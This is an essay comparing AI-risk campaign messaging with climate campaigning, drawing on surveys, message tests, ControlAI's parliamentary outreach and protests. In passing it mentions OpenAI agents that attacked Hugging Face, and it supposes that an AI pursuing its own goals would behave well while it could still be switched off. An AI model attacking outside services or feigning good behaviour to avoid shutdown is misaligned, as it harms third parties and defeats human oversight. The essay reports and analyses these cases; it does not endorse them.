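The group combined the results into an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are best understood as relative, so a 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions.

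If each person read one argument, about 300 people read each. The margin of error on the difference between two arguments would be about 7 points for a yes-or-no outcome such as signing the petition. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the middle. The order may also change with the news. At the peak of the scandal over Grok's sexual images, anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments.

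According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This fits Gamson's theory. But the researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so people who already wanted to act may have been angrier to begin with.

Social Change Lab also has some stake in the result. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent donors, and that fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration limits how much this stake can affect the trial, but an independent group should repeat it.

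### Jobs, children and the least compelling message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a similar conclusion about extinction by a different method. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

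Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People over 65 responded especially strongly to the messages about children and jobs, so an appeal to grandparents may work for AI as it has for the climate.

This method ranks the 18 messages clearly, but one always comes last, even if all of them would persuade people. It also relies on people's judgments of which messages are compelling. In the American climate test by Lake Research Partners, such judgments were a poor guide to which messages raised support.

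The two studies disagree about jobs, which ranked first in America but well below the environment in Britain, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message. Their focus groups also suggest that workers who fall behind may blame themselves rather than anyone else, which is another reason for caution about a jobs message. Participants worried about work but rarely connected that worry to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

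Trippenbach and colleagues also summarise a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Some campaigners cite Seismic for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That fall is doubtful, because Trippenbach and colleagues describe this concern as steady at around 60% across several polls.

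Three psychological reasons have been proposed for why people dismiss warnings of extinction: they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The first is the least secure because it relies on terror management theory, which predicts that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. The third explains the results better, and it implies that a warning about extinction could work if something made the danger feel connected to people's own lives.

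### Where extinction does better

Extinction ranks higher among people's concerns in some other results. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, and that 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns on this risk, which could bias its results, but the wording of the question probably matters more. People who hear "AI" may think of a chatbot and worry about jobs, while people who hear "superhuman AI" have more reason to think about extinction.

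Time also matters, since an argument that doesn't persuade people in one sentence may persuade them over an evening. In March 2026 an audience at Harvard heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. The survey had no control group, and people who attend such a talk are not typical, as the starting median of 50% suggests.

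The American ranking exercise had no control group, but an unpublished master's dissertation compared extinction messages with one. Among 1,200 Americans, fearful and hopeful versions both raised support for regulating AI. The hopeful version raised it most, while the fearful one did more to raise support for a six-month pause. Its author calls the work highly imperfect, but the result illustrates how extinction messages, ranked the least compelling of six themes, might still work better than no message.

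Catastrophe also includes disasters short of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Together with Ward's story about a nerve agent, this suggests that campaigners can warn of mass death more successfully if they describe a weapon people already fear. But such a message is a more natural argument for safeguards against terrorists than for limits on systems that escape human control.

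### A real incident in place of famous names

The newest test comes from Engagious, an American message-testing firm, which ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and regulation.

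In the first round, the script supported its part on catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

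If this finding holds up, present victims and developers' admissions are less useful than campaigners hope. The script already mentioned children and jobs in the first round, but they were not enough to make catastrophe believable. An event that resembled the feared catastrophe helped, even though it had no sympathetic victim.

The evidence is thin, however, because Engagious had no control group and rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. A randomised test with several thousand people could settle the question by giving everyone the same warning about catastrophe and varying only what comes before it: a bereaved family, the Hugging Face attack, or nothing.

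### Does one concern crowd out another?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. People also already worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

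This is good news for a coalition, because campaigners against bias or deepfakes need not fear that talk of extinction will lose them their audience. But people who worry about extinction fear the opposite, that a campaign about present harms will crowd out attention to catastrophe. That fear is mainly about how legislators spend their time and what a coalition prioritizes, which a survey of readers can't measure.

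Engagious found that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% have confidence in voluntary guidelines. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince the public of the extinction risk to win support for measures that would help prevent it. They still need people to care enough to act and to ask for the right measures.

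The fifth premise is weakest on that last point, as restrictions on data centres in two countries show. In 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, approved a huge data centre for Meta. Residents, farmers and Extinction Rebellion activists kept campaigning against it, and Meta abandoned the project in July 2022. The Netherlands later restricted the largest data centres to two sites. In Ireland, campaigners wanted parliament to pass a moratorium, but the grid operator decided on its own in 2021 to stop connecting new data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts. That pause lapsed in December 2025. Both changes affected where companies could put computers but not what they could train on them, which is what concerns people who fear a catastrophe.

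### The London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, and a newer group called Pull the Plug marched together in London past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Google DeepMind. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) lists their demands, including a global pause on frontier AI research and citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would bind the government.

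The marchers did not have to agree on which harm mattered most, because an assembly would decide that later. The climate movement has used assemblies in the same way. However, Macron's citizens' assembly did not propose raising the carbon tax, so an assembly on AI might not choose a pause either.

About 300 people came, which made this PauseAI's largest protest so far. People worried about extinction and people worried about democratic control can evidently form an alliance, but theirs did not draw a large crowd. One march cannot show whether a different emphasis would have drawn more people, particularly for a cause with few established organisations to bring members along.

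### The case for present harms first

Supporters of leading with present harms start from how laws get made. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. If so, a group that discusses only extinction may have no say. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of warnings from experts and famous people, then rose in late August 2025, when news broke of suicides after chatbot conversations. The news about a few families apparently raised more interest in regulation than the warnings had.

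The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives the best reason for caution. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He thinks fears about data centres' effect on the environment already far exceed the reality. A campaigner who privately agrees that fears about water use are exaggerated, but puts them on a leaflet because the issue scored 100 in a survey, deserves his criticism.

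*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that people worried about AI risk should stop correcting neighbours who exaggerate what data centres do, because the corrections sound condescending. This is risky as a policy, though it may be polite at a town meeting. A campaign that knowingly benefits from false claims will find it harder to convince people of an unfamiliar danger. An honest version of the strategy would lead only with harms that the campaigners think are real and serious.

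### The case for stating extinction risk plainly

Other advocates think the extinction framing does poorly in surveys because people have hardly heard the argument that AI could cause extinction. Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners react to a speaker's embarrassment, and take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, so telling them about it matters more than finding a respectable way to persuade them.

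Alfour designed the strategy of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians individually. lgonza and a co-author report in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that about three staff, starting with no contacts in December 2024, persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement by May 2026. Nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians the staff met signed. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters for a much more familiar cause.

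The writers disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. The statement is also milder than the campaign's reputation suggests. It says that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. A politician can sign it without personally predicting that AI will kill everyone. Still, it includes the word "extinction", and members of several parties signed it.

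ControlAI's signatures have not yet led to a law. In March 2026, supporters proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. During the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a binding climate law, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent some 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten of its signatures. Quiet briefings can evidently win endorsements, but campaigners may need more members of the public behind them to turn those endorsements into law.

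### The case for combining them

In a combined campaign, advocates would start with present harms, then say openly that the same companies could cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that warning about catastrophe need not weaken concern about present harms. Engagious's script took this approach with both conservatives and liberals, although the real incident in the middle of the script seems to have mattered a lot. The approach is also more honest than recruiting people through one concern and revealing another later.

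The difficulty is agreeing on what to ask for. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks groups as different as screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and AI researchers might find a common aim if they met regularly. Anton Leicht doubts it. A campaign for independent testing and incident reporting would help both the chatbot families and people who fear extinction, but it would help screenwriters much less.

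In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht also objects to how advocates would build such a movement, and warns that they are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. He does not object to people organising themselves, but worries that if advocates with money and a strategy incubate popular groups, opponents will call the groups fake, and real grassroots campaigns will lose credibility too. The neighbours of data centres organised without help from people who fear extinction, which is a reason to approach them as allies rather than create imitations of their groups.

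Anger can do worse harm than bad publicity. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre found that 13 shots had been fired at his door and a note left there reading "NO DATA CENTERS". One attack apparently involved fear of extinction and the other a local grievance, so both frames carry this danger. A campaign that names culprits has a particular duty to give angry people lawful ways to act.

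### The case against a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should avoid "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Viewers would start to wonder how serious the asteroid was. The essay acknowledges that AI safety is political, because it needs laws and treaties, and recommends recruiting champions in both parties.

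The essay's main evidence is the climate movement, which became partisan even though it had a universal cause and used polar bears as a symbol. The essay blames companies that wanted to delay regulation, remedies that suited the left, and activists who commented on everything. The activists' commentary explains less than the essay suggests, because most of America's partisan gap on warming opened before climate justice became prominent. If a universal message did not protect the climate movement from its opponents, staying silent on other issues may not protect AI campaigners either. One reader replied that avoiding the left had already done harm, because it left safety-minded people not suspicious enough of commercial motives when AI companies offered them jobs.

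Still, an organisation that campaigns on AI gains little from taking a position on Gaza, and Fridays for Future shows how much it can lose. The advice to avoid unrelated causes is harder to apply to AI's present harms, which are related to catastrophe risk but not quite the same problem. A sensible test is whether a remedy for a present harm would also help reduce catastrophe risk. By that test, the campaign should include independent testing of chatbots but not rules on data centres' noise.

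These harms are also less partisan than climate change. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and note that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Republicans, Democrats and independents all oppose data centres in their area. Bipartisan support can disappear quickly, as it did for the Green New Deal when Republican voters learned who was sponsoring it. To keep it, campaigners will need Republican sponsors for their bills from the start.

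### Victims who are already alive

Climate campaigners shifted their emphasis from future generations to people alive today. Many who warn about AI don't need to make that shift, because they expect a catastrophe within years, whose victims would include most of their audience.

This removes several problems with the future-generations frame. The non-identity problem does not apply to people who already exist. Discounting also matters much less. At 3% a year, a million dollars of damage counts as about $744,000 today if it happens in ten years, but only $52,000 if it happens in a century. And people don't need to care about strangers in 2400 the way they care about their own grandchildren.

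The closest climate counterpart may therefore be the messages in Potential Energy's recent tests that presented readers as victims of overheating and unfair costs, which did well. An AI version might say, "A few companies are gambling with your family's lives, and they never asked you." It has a culprit, a wrong and living people who bear the risk, without relying on anyone's grief. Its weakness is that those people don't feel harmed. It also has no natural spokesperson like Thunberg, who could represent the threatened generation because her listeners did not belong to it, whereas AI puts the speaker and the listeners in the same danger.

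A short deadline also limits which parts of the climate strategy are worth copying. Mainstream organisations had adopted the language of climate justice by the Paris summit, but that was sixteen years after *Greenhouse Gangsters*. Boulder sued in 2018 and still doesn't know whether its case can proceed. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of climate and inequality campaigns, calls a struggle of people and experts against companies and governments "AT BEST slow going" and says there probably isn't time for it. Zeewolde's campaigners won in 17 months, but they only had to stop one building.

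Campaigners should be careful about relying on the deadline, though. If they say catastrophe is three years away and it doesn't come, they will lose credibility even if the danger remains. A long campaign makes sense for someone who thinks catastrophe might be 20 years away, and a short series of briefings for someone who expects it in two. Since nobody knows which timeline is right, there is a case for doing both.

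### A danger that may give little warning

Warming gets worse gradually and visibly. People can see the floods, and scientists can often estimate how much warming contributed to them. An AI catastrophe might come with much less warning. A system that pursued goals of its own could have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

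Visible damage has helped the climate movement less than its supporters expected, so in this respect the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks. Researchers found that extreme weather had very little effect on American concern about the climate, and Germany's deadly summer of 2026 did not lead to large protests that November. AI incidents may likewise fade from memory, or even reassure people if the company fixes the fault quickly, because a contained failure can look like proof that the safeguards work.

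Partial success may also be worth less in preventing an AI catastrophe than in limiting climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted reduces the damage a little, so a climate movement that wins half of what it wants has still achieved something, and it can try again after a defeat. A rule that delays an uncontrollable AI system by six months may save nobody unless people use the time to make the system safe. A movement that waits for the victims of a catastrophe to strengthen its case might have no chance to campaign afterwards.

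AI campaigners therefore depend on small incidents as evidence for their warnings, as climate campaigners depend on floods, but they can't observe those incidents for themselves. The Australian government learned about the breach of its Medicare portal months later, from the company responsible. This makes prompt public reporting of incidents unusually valuable. It would reduce the risk directly by letting others guard against the same failure, and it would help the public judge whether the campaigners' warnings are coming true.
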